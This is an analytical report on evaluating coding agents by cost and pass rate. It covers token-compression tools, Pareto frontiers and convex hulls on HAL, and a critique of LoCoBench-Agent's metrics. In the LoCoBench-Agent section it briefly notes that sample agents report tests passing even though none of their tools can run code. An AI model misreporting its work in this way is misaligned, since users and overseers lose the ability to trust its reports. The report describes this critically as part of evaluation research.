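RTK-ML removed over a third of the tool-output tokens, but its runs cost more. Headroom had the fewest turns and by far the highest cost, so counting turns would also have ranked the set-ups wrongly. RTK's small saving is doubtful because it could not be distinguished from chance on the 27 tasks the researchers had held back for confirmation.

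The breakdown of the cost explains why there was so little to save. Cache writes made up 44.3% of it, cache reads 35.4%, output 10.4% and ordinary input 1.3%. The researchers could not explain the remaining 8.7%, though some of it was probably hidden reasoning. Most of the cached text was Claude Code's own instructions and tool definitions, which these tools cannot change. When Weinberger and Hozez traced costs in 1,212 sessions, tool output accounted for only 3.3%. Removing 38.4% of that saves about 1.3% of the cost, which a few extra turns can easily cancel out. The RTK-ML runs did take more turns, and in the earlier part of the experiment, the extra cost of diagnosis, editing and testing was about four times what RTK-ML had saved during searching.

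Bai and colleagues also found that cached text dominated the cost, but in their runs of Sonnet 4.5, cache reads cost the most, ahead of cache writes. Their longer runs probably explain the difference. The provider charges 1.25 times the input price to write a token to the cache and a tenth of the input price each time it is read, so the reads together cost more than the write only after 13 further calls. The runs by Weinberger and Hozez averaged fewer than five turns, while a run that Bai and colleagues describe as representative took 31.

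Shortening the output can also cause an agent to make errors. In an earlier round of testing, Claude Code sent its search results to another command that counted them. RTK-ML had already replaced the results with a condensed list, so the count was wrong. This caused all four failures of that set-up. Before the main experiment, the researchers changed RTK-ML to leave output alone when it is sent to another command.

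The results depend on the agent. Weinberger and Hozez repeated the Headroom comparison on 40 tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Luna, where Headroom lowered the cost by 12.5%. Each set-up passed 39 of the 40 tasks. But the jobs took more than three times as long with Headroom, which a comparison of cost alone would not have shown. Headroom's counter recorded no compressed text in either agent, so the researchers could not say why it raised the cost in one and lowered it in the other.

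These results may not generalise far. The tasks were short, and Claude Code passed nearly all of them, so the experiment could not have detected a small loss of quality. The text that such tools can shorten made up about 30% of the estimated cost in 41 ordinary sessions with developers, against 6% in the benchmark sessions, so the possible saving is larger in ordinary sessions. Weinberger and Hozez, who work at the company PointFive, set up every tool themselves, and none of the vendors checked the configurations.

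Weinberger and Hozez also describe their costs as billed by the provider, but the figures come from a field in Claude Code's output. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that the software estimates this field locally from a stored price table. They concluded that Anthropic had charged the standard price for Sonnet 5, not an introductory one, because the standard price matched the recorded costs. That match may only show which price the software had stored. The comparison between set-ups is probably still valid, since all four used the same software, but the dollar amounts are less certain than "billed" suggests.

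### Counting failed attempts

Providers charge for tokens whether or not the agent succeeds, so cost per task has to include failures. Leaving them out can reverse a comparison. Suppose two agents each pass eight tasks out of ten. Agent A spends $1.00 on each pass and $4.00 on each failure, because it keeps trying. Agent B spends $1.20 on every task. Agent A is cheaper if only passes are counted, but over all ten tasks it averages $1.60 per task, compared with $1.20 for Agent B.

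| | Average over passes | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $1.00 | $1.60 |
| Agent B | $1.20 | $1.20 |

Agent A looks cheaper if only the successes count, but a user who gives both agents the same ten tasks pays a third more for A.

Agents differ in how many extra tokens they use on tasks they fail. Bai and colleagues compared the 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 that none solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens per task on the unsolved ones, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. Unsolved tasks are probably harder and need more reading, but all eight models faced the same ones, so the difference in extra tokens comes from the models. Averaging token use over only the solved tasks would hide this difference.

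If failed attempts are included, an agent that gives up quickly lowers its average cost. Weinberger and Hozez saw something similar in a smaller test on 40 tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a single chance to propose an edit. Compressing the code it received cut the cost by 59%, but only 15 of the edits could be applied, compared with 27 without compression. Each edit had to quote the existing code exactly, and the compression had altered it. The average cost per attempt should therefore be reported with the pass rate. Another option is to divide total spending by the number of successes, as Weinberger and Hozez did in their main experiment.

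Logs can understate an agent's usage. Anthropic warns that if Claude Code crashes, its final message may show a cost of zero even though the session used tokens. One of the token counts that Claude Code reports also leaves out everything its subagents used, so an agent that delegates most of its reading would appear to use very few tokens. The cost estimate and the token counts for each model do include subagent usage.

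### API prices and subscriptions

Benchmarks usually calculate cost from API prices, the per-token rates that providers charge developers. Artificial Analysis does this, but notes that many people use coding agents through a subscription instead. A subscriber pays a fixed fee, so one more task costs nothing extra until the plan's usage limit is reached. At $100 a month, each task costs $2 for someone who completes 50 and 20 cents for someone who completes 500, whatever the tokens would have cost through the API. For subscribers, the useful measure is how much of the limit a task uses, which depends on each provider's rules for its plans.

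Bai and colleagues argue that flat fees suit chat products much better than agents, because chat users consume a fairly predictable number of tokens. In their comparison, an agent's coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Agents also predict their own use poorly. When asked to estimate their token use before starting, all eight models tended to guess too low, and the correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39.

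Large customers may not pay the published rate either. Anthropic negotiates discounts for high volumes, and it charges 10% more on recent models to keep processing in the United States. API prices are still the most practical common scale for comparing agents, because anyone can look them up and repeat the calculation. But for a team that pays through a plan or a contract, the agent with the lower benchmark cost could be the more expensive one.

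## What does a Pareto frontier show that a ranking does not?

A ranking orders configurations by one number, usually the pass rate, and leaves out what each one cost. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), a public site from Princeton researchers, two entries tie for first place on SciCode, a benchmark in which agents program scientific algorithms. Both passed 9.2% of the tasks, but OpenAI's o3, in a scaffold with tools, cost $111.11 for the whole benchmark, while the smaller o4-mini, in a simpler scaffold, cost $1.74. The o4-mini entry is therefore the better choice for anyone who cares only about pass rate and cost. A Pareto frontier leaves out any entry, such as the o3 one, that another entry beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. It keeps the rest without ranking them.

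### Domination and the frontier

Write *P*(*x*) for the pass rate of a configuration *x* and *C*(*x*) for its cost. Then *x* dominates *y* if

*P*(*x*) ≥ *P*(*y*) and *C*(*x*) ≤ *C*(*y*),

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. The frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which compares systems that choose a model for each request, uses this definition, and Jarmak applies the same one to coding agents.

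If *x* dominates *y*, then *x* is the better choice for everyone who wants more tasks passed and a lower bill, however they weigh the two. Sometimes one configuration dominates all the others, but more often several remain undominated. Each of these is a *non-dominant optimum*, meaning it is best for some preference, such as the highest pass rate below a certain price, but doesn't beat the others on both measures. LoCoBench-Agent found that no agent was best on both comprehension and efficiency, so its frontier has more than one point.

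To find a frontier:

1. Sort the configurations from cheapest to most expensive. If two cost the same, put the one with the higher pass rate first.
2. Keep the cheapest.
3. Go down the list, and keep a configuration only if its pass rate is higher than that of every configuration kept so far.
4. If two configurations tie exactly on both measures, neither dominates the other, so keep both or neither.

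The cheapest configuration is always on the Pareto frontier, even if it passes almost no tasks. So being on the frontier doesn't mean a configuration is good enough to use.

### Four runs of Claude Code

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper. The agent gets the paper's codebase, installs the dependencies, runs the code and answers questions about the output. HAL published four Claude Code results on this benchmark in early December 2025, all from runs that Nicholas Carlini had submitted. The cost listed for each result is for one run through all 45 tasks.

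| Model in Claude Code | Pass rate | Cost | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.67% | $65.58 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.22% | $68.33 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.78% | $87.16 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.22% | $331.79 | all three |

The table is sorted by cost, lowest first. Pass rate rises across the first three rows, so all three are on the frontier. Opus 4.1 is off the frontier because it passed the fewest tasks and cost the most. A ranking by pass rate would place it just behind Sonnet 4, with two fewer tasks passed, and would not show that it cost five times as much.

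Price explains part of that difference. HAL's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of Opus 4.1's prices. At the Opus 4.5 prices, the Opus 4.1 run would have cost $110.60, and the other three runs would still dominate it.

HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page warns that the dollar amounts ignore the discount for repeated text, so the real bills were probably lower. The $2.75 difference between the two Sonnet models is small enough that a second run might reverse it, in which case Sonnet 4.5 would dominate Sonnet 4.

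### The convex hull

Even if the costs are exactly right, Sonnet 4 is a poor buy. Someone could give Sonnet 4.5 a random 96% of the tasks and skip the others. On average, this would cost the same $65.58 and pass 59.7% of all the tasks, 13 points more than Sonnet 4.

Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024), in *RouterBench*, set out the arithmetic behind this. If a share *t* of the tasks, picked at random, goes to configuration A and the rest to configuration B, then on average

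cost = *t C*(A) + (1 − *t*) *C*(B)

pass rate = *t P*(A) + (1 − *t*) *P*(B)

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, these points trace the straight line between A and B on a chart of pass rate against cost, so any point on the line is available. Doing nothing is also a configuration, and it sits at the chart's origin because it has zero cost and zero passes. The best mixes form the upper edge of the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points.

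This edge runs from the origin to the configuration with the most passes per dollar, then to the one that adds the most passes per extra dollar, and so on until it reaches the highest pass rate. Among the four Claude Code runs, it goes first to Sonnet 4.5, which has 0.911 percentage points per dollar, compared with 0.892 for Opus 4.5 and 0.712 for Sonnet 4. It then continues to Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 lies well below the edge.

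*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) draws the convex hull on HAL's charts because users can choose between agents at random. The hull includes the origin because users can decide not to deploy an agent. HAL calls this line the Pareto frontier, so a configuration that no other dominates can still fall below it and get a "No" on the site. HAL's *Claude Code* page marks only Opus 4.5 as on the frontier.

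Sonnet 4.5 misses out because HAL compares it with all 49 results on CORE-Bench Hard, including those from two other scaffolds, CORE-Agent and the HAL Generalist Agent. Nine of the 49 are undominated:

| Model | Scaffold | Pass rate | Cost | Best mix at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | HAL Generalist | 8.89% | $2.05 | on the hull |
| GPT-OSS-120B, two effort settings | CORE-Agent | 11.11% | $4.21 | 11.2% |
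| DeepSeek V3.1 | CORE-Agent | 20.00% | $12.55 | on the hull |
| GPT-5, medium effort | CORE-Agent | 26.67% | $31.76 | 34.9% |
| o4-mini, high effort | HAL Generalist | 35.56% | $45.37 | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | 46.67% | $65.58 | 61.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 62.22% | $68.33 | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.78% | $87.16 | on the hull |

Only three of the nine are on the hull. For the price of Sonnet 4.5, a user could send about three quarters of the tasks to Opus 4.5 and the rest to DeepSeek V3.1, and pass 63.2% of them on average. That is one percentage point better than Sonnet 4.5, or less than half a task out of 45, so the "No" for Sonnet 4.5 is much weaker than the one for Opus 4.1.

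### When random mixing is not a real option

The averages in the formula hold only over many tasks. A developer with one bug to fix gets either Opus 4.5, which passes 78% of the time, or DeepSeek V3.1, which passes 20%, and would not choose between them at random.

Skipped tasks add nothing to the calculated cost, but if a team has to finish all its work, a person must do them, and the cost should include that person's time. Using Sonnet 4.5 for some tasks and skipping the rest looks less attractive once an engineer has to do the remaining 4%.

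Other obstacles are practical. A company that has approved only one provider can't send a quarter of its work to another. Quality is also uneven in a mix. In the mix with DeepSeek V3.1, four out of five tasks sent to DeepSeek fail. If the tests catch those failures, the harm is limited, but if the code looks finished, a reviewer who doesn't know which agent wrote it has to distrust all the code.

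For users like these, all undominated configurations are relevant, including those below the hull. Suppose a team can't mix agents and can spend an average of $1.50 per task. Sonnet 4 costs $1.46 and Sonnet 4.5 costs $1.52, so Sonnet 4 is the best of the four within that budget. It is a non-dominant optimum, but only for budgets from $1.46 to just under $1.52.

Random mixing is also the crudest way to combine agents, because it ignores differences between tasks. A router, a program that picks a model for each request, can send easy tasks to the cheap model and hard ones to the expensive model. Hu and colleagues therefore use the best random mix as a baseline and consider a router worthwhile only if it does better.

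### Where the practice came from

Two years earlier, the same group had argued for reporting cost alongside pass rate in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). Like Jarmak, they objected that retries alone can raise a pass rate. For example, the success rate of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, rose from near zero on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

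They tested their argument on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They reran three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, which run the code they have written and try to repair it when it fails. They compared these with simpler approaches that anyone could set up. One, "warming", asks GPT-4 up to five times and makes its output more random with later tries. Another, "escalation", starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one whenever the code fails the example tests. These are some of the averages over five runs:

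| Approach | Pass rate | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, asked once | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, asked once | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

A ranking by pass rate puts LDB first. The frontier chart shows that warming achieves nearly the same pass rate for less than half the cost, and that GPT-4 with a single try dominates LATS at about a seventieth of the cost. The three papers that introduced the agents had not presented cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the field had credited complex designs with gains that simple retrying could produce.

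GPT-4 asked once is undominated, but Kapoor and colleagues leave it off their frontier because they also require points to lie on the convex hull. A random mix of escalation and warming would pass 91.2% of the problems for the same $1.93. A sensible mix, such as escalation, can do much better than a random one. Choosing randomly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would pass about 75.7% for $0.27, whereas escalation passed 85.0%.

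Kapoor and colleagues' method has lasted better than this particular comparison, which rests on narrow evidence. HumanEval problems are short, and each came with example tests that showed when to retry. Jarmak points out that the study did not establish the same result for work on whole codebases, and Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection and debugging help on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

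### What HAL found across nine benchmarks

HAL applied that method on a much larger scale. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, making 21,730 task attempts at a cost of about $40,000. Before HAL, researchers had run only two of the nine benchmarks with the same scaffold for four or more of these models, which made most comparisons between models unreliable. HAL's software runs any scaffold on any of the benchmarks, records every model call, and adds up tokens and costs. It uses hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The reported costs use prices from September 24, 2025.

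The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, in seven benchmarks, followed by GPT-5 and the low-effort setting of o4-mini with four each. DeepSeek R1 was never on it. These counts appear to use the convex hull, so the share of models that no other model dominated was probably higher.

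Being on or near the frontier is a poor guide to a model's usefulness. Kapoor and colleagues calculated each model's distance from the frontier, after putting cost on a logarithmic scale and rescaling both measures. Gemini 2.0 Flash was closest, with an average distance of 0.003. On CORE-Bench Hard its distance was only 0.013, but it never passed more than 11% of the tasks. It was near the frontier because it was cheap, and accuracy on the frontier is low at low cost. DeepSeek R1, which never reached the frontier, was closer on average (0.137) than Opus 4.1 (0.262), which reached it once.

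Measuring tokens instead of dollars changed which models were on the frontier. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it ran, but on the dollar frontier only for CORE-Bench Hard. Its input tokens cost 12 times as much as GPT-5's and its output tokens 7.5 times as much, so it could use few tokens and still be expensive. A price cut like the one OpenAI made for o3 can also put a dominated configuration on the dollar frontier without changing the token frontier. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people choosing a product need dollar costs, whereas researchers studying whether a design is better may want a measure that doesn't change with the market. They recommended publishing token counts as well, so that anyone can redraw the chart with current prices.

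Higher reasoning effort often moved a configuration away from the frontier. In 21 of 36 comparisons, it left the pass rate the same or lower. With CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.1 passed 51.11% of the tasks for $412.42 without extra reasoning and 42.22% for $509.95 at high effort, so the setting without extra reasoning dominated.

The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold passed 42.3% of tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold passed 40.0% for $1,577. Scaffolds also mattered in later work on coding agents. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write the rules of a running video game, paired models with Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode to make 20 configurations. Some with the same pass rate differed 25-fold in cost, and every configuration on the frontier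 used Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared different scaffolds on the same model. Goose was on the frontier with both models tested, and OpenHands-SDK dominated OpenCode, with the same pass rate at a lower cost.

The chart doesn't show why a configuration falls behind. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* links OpenCode's cost to turns in which the agent did nothing, about two per task compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose. But the paper also reports a 40-fold gap in tokens, and two such turns out of 20 or more can explain only a small part of it.

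HAL has limits as evidence about coding agents. Most of its results come from a single run, so some steps on its frontiers may be due to chance. Only two of its benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 tasks) and CORE-Bench Hard, clearly require work in an existing codebase. HAL's costs for SWE-Agent, its specialised scaffold for SWE-bench, left out the discount for repeated text. By November 2026 the site had grown to 26,597 attempts, but the team had paused adding new models, and the newest models in its CORE-Bench results date from November 2025.

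### Which point to choose

Among configurations on a Pareto frontier, passing more tasks always costs more. On the *GameLogicBench* frontier, the cheapest configuration passes 31.94% of the tasks, while the one with the highest pass rate passes 52.78% and costs 123 times as much. The frontier shows this tradeoff, but whether the extra 21 percentage points are worth the money depends on how a failed task would affect the user.

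Jarmak recommends drawing the frontier first and then applying limits, such as a minimum pass rate or a maximum cost per task. In the Claude Code example, a team that needs a pass rate of at least 60% can choose between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If it also sets a maximum of $70 per run, only Sonnet 4.5 remains. If the limits don't narrow the choice to one model, the team has to assign a dollar value to errors.

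Limits can also apply to something the chart omits. In Weinberger and Hozez's test with Codex CLI, Codex with Headroom dominated Codex alone on cost and pass rate, but its jobs took far longer. With time as a third measure, neither dominates the other. Adding measures generally leaves more configurations undominated, and with enough measures nearly every configuration is on the frontier.

The cost of finding a good configuration is usually missing from the chart too. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) used an automatic search to find cheaper prompts for a question-answering system. The prompts cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, with similar accuracy. But the search cost a few dollars, which the savings covered only after about 1,300 questions, so a team with 200 questions would have lost money by moving to the better point on the chart.

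### Configurations nobody has tested

A frontier covers only the configurations that someone has run. In late November 2025, HAL published results for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard using CORE-Agent, the scaffold it used to compare models. Opus 4.5 passed 42.22% of the tasks for $168.99, and the highest score was still 51.11%, from Opus 4.1 at $412.42. About a week later, Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, where it passed 77.78% for $87.16. Changing the scaffold had nearly doubled the pass rate and nearly halved the cost, and Opus 4.1 was no longer on the frontier. HAL's *CORE-Agent* page still marks the $412.42 run as on the frontier. The page's marks match a frontier drawn without the Claude Code runs, so HAL probably hasn't updated them.

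The HAL team could not say why the scaffold made such a difference. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted on December 3, 2025, suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hold stronger models back. Claude Code did not help every model, since Opus 4.1 scored nine points lower with it than with CORE-Agent. The team had assumed that it could change the model and keep the same scaffold, but now doubts this.

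Carlini also found faults in the grading. The team removed one task that could no longer run and accepted correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected. Opus 4.5's score then rose to 95.5%, and HAL declared the benchmark solved. The leaderboard gives a corrected score only for Opus 4.5. Other agents may have lost points to the same faults, so charting 95.5% next to their uncorrected scores could exaggerate Opus 4.5's lead.

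Ten models, five scaffolds and three effort settings make 150 configurations. A run of CORE-Bench Hard cost HAL $109 on average, so running each configuration once would cost about $16,000. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) presents CC-GITTINS, a method for estimating the frontier from partial tests. It decides which configurations to test next and recommends a set before testing is complete. On HotpotQA and Stack Overflow questions, its recommendations were close to the true frontier after spending 10% of the cost of testing everything. At 30%, it recovered the whole frontier for Stack Overflow but only part of it for HotpotQA. Those results come from one random seed and from question answering, not changes to a codebase. The method also chooses from a list drawn up in advance, so it could not have recommended Claude Code for CORE-Bench Hard unless Claude Code was already on the list.

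## How did one benchmark score comprehension and efficiency together?

*LoCoBench-Agent*, released by Salesforce AI Research in November 2025, gives one score for comprehension and another for efficiency, each an average of several metrics, instead of the pass rate and cost used in the charts so far. The researchers found that models with higher comprehension tended to have lower efficiency. They concluded that this conflict is built into current agents, but their tables support a much weaker conclusion.

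### The tasks

The researchers adapted the benchmark's 8,000 tasks from *LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Salesforce benchmark that tested models without tools. To make the tasks, Qiu, Liu and colleagues automatically generated 1,000 software projects, 100 in each of ten programming languages, and had a language model write eight tasks for each project. The tasks cover explaining code, understanding a system's architecture, investigating a bug, adding a feature, restructuring code across files, writing integration tests, checking security and continuing work over several sessions. The median project has 26 files and 5,800 lines of code, and the largest has about 41,000 lines.

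Because the projects are invented, a model can't answer from memory of a famous codebase. But they also have no real bug reports or accepted fixes to compare an agent's work with.

### A session

In the earlier benchmark, the model received the relevant files in one prompt. In *LoCoBench-Agent* it usually starts with only the project's README, a list of the project's files and the names of those where the program starts, and it has to find and read the code itself using eight tools:

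- Four tools work on files. They read a file, write a file, replace text in a file and list a folder.
- Three tools look for exact or similar text. One searches the code for a pattern, another finds files whose names match a pattern, and another finds files from an approximate name.
- One tool searches by meaning. It represents each function or class as a list of numbers and returns the code whose numbers are closest to those of the query, so it can find relevant code that doesn't contain the words in the query.

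None of the eight runs code, yet the sample conversations in the paper show agents running tests and reporting that they passed.

A session lasts at most 50 turns or 60 minutes. As the conversation fills the model's context window, the software shortens files the agent hasn't used recently, then has the model summarise older turns, and as a last resort keeps only the last two turns and the current state of the project.

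Follow-up messages lead the agent from exploring to planning, writing code and checking it. In one sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to change a C program that routes requests to other services so that it can reload its settings without a restart. The agent reads six files and searches for code that handles threads. The user then tells it to implement improvements, and it writes five new files and reports that all eight tests pass. The paper numbers this as ten turns, but five of them are the user's messages. If the published averages use the same numbering, an average of 12 turns means about six replies from the agent.

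### The comprehension score

The comprehension score is the plain average of five metrics:

- *Execution success* measures how many kinds of tool the agent used and how often its tool calls worked.
- *Memory retention* measures whether the agent refers correctly to files, functions and variables from earlier in the conversation (60% of the metric) and stays on topic (40%).
- *Cross-file consistency* measures whether the modified files follow the project's naming (40%), import its code correctly (40%) and match its style (20%).
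- *Dependency traversal* is the share of imports that point to something that exists, multiplied by the share of references to code in other files that are valid.
- *Solution usability* measures how readable (40%), maintainable (40%) and well documented (20%) the new code is.

The name "execution success" suggests that the agent's program ran, but the formula is only about tools:

execution success = (different tools used / tools available) × (successful tool calls / all tool calls)

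An agent that uses three of the eight tools without an error scores 0.375, while one that uses all eight with a tenth of its calls failing scores 0.9. The researchers wanted to reward agents that explore with a variety of tools instead of repeating a few. Variety may help an agent find code it would otherwise miss, but an agent can also use every tool and still understand very little of the codebase.

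Some of the other metrics come closer to measuring comprehension. Dependency traversal, for example, would catch an agent importing a module that doesn't exist, which shows that the agent has misunderstood the project. But a change can follow the project's conventions, refer only to real functions and still be wrong. The researchers list compiling and passing tests among the benchmark's criteria for success, but neither score includes a test-pass rate. In the earlier benchmark, functional correctness, which included compilation and tests, counted for 30% of the combined score. Even there, the unit-test results were useless for comparing models, because all 13 that Qiu and colleagues tested scored 0.199 or 0.200.

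### The efficiency score

The efficiency score averages four metrics, after a rescaling that puts each between 0.40 and 0.90:

- *Runtime efficiency* starts at 1 and subtracts penalties for slow patterns, such as nested loops, in the files the agent modified.
- *Memory efficiency* does the same for patterns that use a lot of memory, such as unnecessary copies of data.
- *Information coverage* compares the number of relevant files the agent read with the number of files it modified.
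- *Long-range dependency resolution* is the share of modified files that the agent had read before modifying them.

None of these counts tokens, money, time or turns, so "efficiency" has a different meaning here from its usual one for coding agents. Runtime and memory efficiency describe the program the agent wrote. An agent could spend a fortune writing a fast program and score well on both. The other two describe the agent's reading habits, and they reward reading:

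information coverage = relevant files read / (files modified + 1)

The session-timeout task from earlier shows the effect. Both agents searched the code, opened files and edited them, so each used three of the eight tools. The quick agent read and changed the settings file. The thorough agent also read the login code, the request handler and the background job, and it changed both the settings file and the job.

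| | Quick search | Broad read |
|---|---|---|
| Execution success | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Relevant files read | 1 | 4 |
| Files modified | 1 | 2 |
| Information coverage | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Modified files read first | 100% | 100% |
| Tokens sent | 28,700 | 83,300 |

The thorough agent gets the higher efficiency score even though it sent 2.9 times as many tokens. It would still score higher if only the two files that needed changing counted as relevant, since its information coverage would then be 0.67. The two agents' comprehension scores would be about the same, because both made tidy edits that refer only to code that exists. Only the thorough agent noticed the background job, but the comprehension score doesn't measure that.

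Another problem with the metric for reading before modifying is that an agent can't read a file before creating it. If new files count as modified, the Claude session described above scores zero, even though the agent read six existing files before writing anything. The published averages suggest that new files do count. Without the rescaling, the six models had first read only 3% to 24% of the files they modified. This is more likely because most of those files were new than because the agents mostly changed existing files they had never opened.

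### The results

The researchers ran six models in the same scaffold on all 8,000 tasks. The last column shows domination on the two scores, as defined earlier.

| Model | Comprehension | Efficiency | Turns per task | Files modified | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7443 | 0.5997 | 19.35 | 34,988 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.7336 | 0.6332 | 12.33 | 12,033 | none |
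| GPT-5 | 0.7264 | 0.6039 | 14.43 | 8,583 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7231 | 0.6208 | 12.96 | 10,029 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7211 | 0.6313 | 9.81 | 11,115 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7085 | 0.6239 | 10.36 | 11,932 | Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o |

The file counts are totals over the whole benchmark. Gemini modified about 4.4 files per task, and the other models modified between 1.1 and 1.5. The scores barely changed with codebase size.

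Newer models have replaced all six. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, looked at the most recent leading models in October 2026, which were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The developers' reports on these models used nine coding benchmarks, not including *LoCoBench-Agent*.

The researchers reported a correlation of −0.42 between the comprehension and efficiency scores. The upper-right corner of their chart, where both scores would be high, was empty. They attributed the conflict to an "inherent architectural constraint" that gradual improvement would not remove. They also combined the scores into a single "balance score" and estimated that a 5–10% improvement was still possible. Salesforce AI Research's *Beyond 100K Tokens*, a summary for businesses, advises buyers to ask whether they need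 deep understanding or fast execution and warns, "You may not get both."

### Is the corner empty?

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are on the frontier, because Sonnet dominates the other four models. Anyone who accepts these scores would choose between these two. Gemini's comprehension score is 1.5% higher than Sonnet's, and Sonnet's efficiency score is 5.6% higher than Gemini's.

Whether the corner for high comprehension and high efficiency is empty depends on where it starts. If it starts at the six-model average on each score, it contains Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest efficiency and the second-highest comprehension. If it means the area beyond every tested model, it is empty on any such chart, because a frontier consists of the best results so far. A frontier with more than one point also always slopes downward, so a two-point frontier shows that no tested model came first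 on both scores, but not that none could.

The case for an inherent constraint is weaker still, because Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, on both comprehension (0.7336 vs. 0.7231) and efficiency (0.6332 vs. 0.6208). The benchmark also tested only one scaffold, so its results don't show how the same models would perform with different tools or instructions. When HAL moved Opus 4.5 to a different scaffold, the model's pass rate nearly doubled and its cost nearly halved.

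### Where the gap between the two best models comes from

The researchers explain the trade-off as a matter of exploration. In their account, an agent that reads more understands more, but it also lengthens the conversation and becomes less efficient. The individual metrics for the two models on the frontier tell a different story:

| Metric | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
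| **Comprehension** | | | |
| Execution success | 0.896 | 0.794 | +0.102 |
| Memory retention | 0.346 | 0.330 | +0.016 |
| Cross-file consistency | 0.929 | 0.955 | −0.026 |
| Dependency traversal | 0.708 | 0.785 | −0.077 |
| Solution usability | 0.842 | 0.804 | +0.038 |
| **Efficiency** | | | |
| Runtime efficiency | 0.740 | 0.767 | −0.027 |
| Memory efficiency | 0.643 | 0.732 | −0.089 |
| Information coverage | 0.549 | 0.571 | −0.022 |
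| Long-range dependency resolution | 0.466 | 0.463 | +0.003 |

Gemini's lead in comprehension depends on execution success, the metric for using many tools. If the score averaged only the other four metrics, Sonnet 4.5 would lead by 0.718 to 0.706. It would then rank first among the six models in both comprehension and efficiency, and the frontier would no longer show a trade-off between the two.

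Most of the efficiency gap doesn't come from exploration either. About 87% of it comes from runtime and memory efficiency, which are scored on the code the models wrote. Gemini's programs contained more patterns that use a lot of memory. That may be a real weakness, but it isn't a result of reading more of the codebase.

Berndt and colleagues describe testing whether a group of metrics measures one underlying ability by checking whether the metrics rise and fall together. In these tables, they often don't. Across the six models, memory retention and dependency traversal have a correlation of −0.89, although both count toward comprehension. Information coverage and long-range dependency resolution, which both count toward efficiency, have a correlation of −0.76. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but metrics that move in opposite directions are a poor basis for a claim about comprehension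 or efficiency in general.

### One model produces the correlation

A correlation runs from −1, when one measure always falls in a straight line as the other rises, to +1, when they rise together. Zero means there is no straight-line relationship. The researchers published several correlations across models, and the six-model table allows a rough check:

| Measures compared | Published | From the table | Without Gemini |
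|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and efficiency | −0.42 | −0.48 | +0.03 |
| Files modified and comprehension | +0.23 | +0.71 | −0.22 |
| Files modified and efficiency | −0.68 | −0.58 | +0.89 |
| Turns and efficiency | −0.71 | −0.85 | −0.73 |

The published figures don't match the table exactly, perhaps because the researchers calculated them from more detailed data, such as separate points for each difficulty level. For comprehension and efficiency, the published value is close to the one calculated from the table, but the relationship depends entirely on Gemini, which has the highest comprehension and the lowest efficiency. There is essentially no relationship among the other five models.

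Even with Gemini, six points say little. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a correlation *r* from *n* points is to convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = −0.42, *z* is −0.448. With six points, the standard error is 0.577, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from −1.58 to +0.68. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.92 to +0.59. The data are compatible with a strong conflict, with no relationship and with a fairly strong tendency for the better model on one score to be better on the other.

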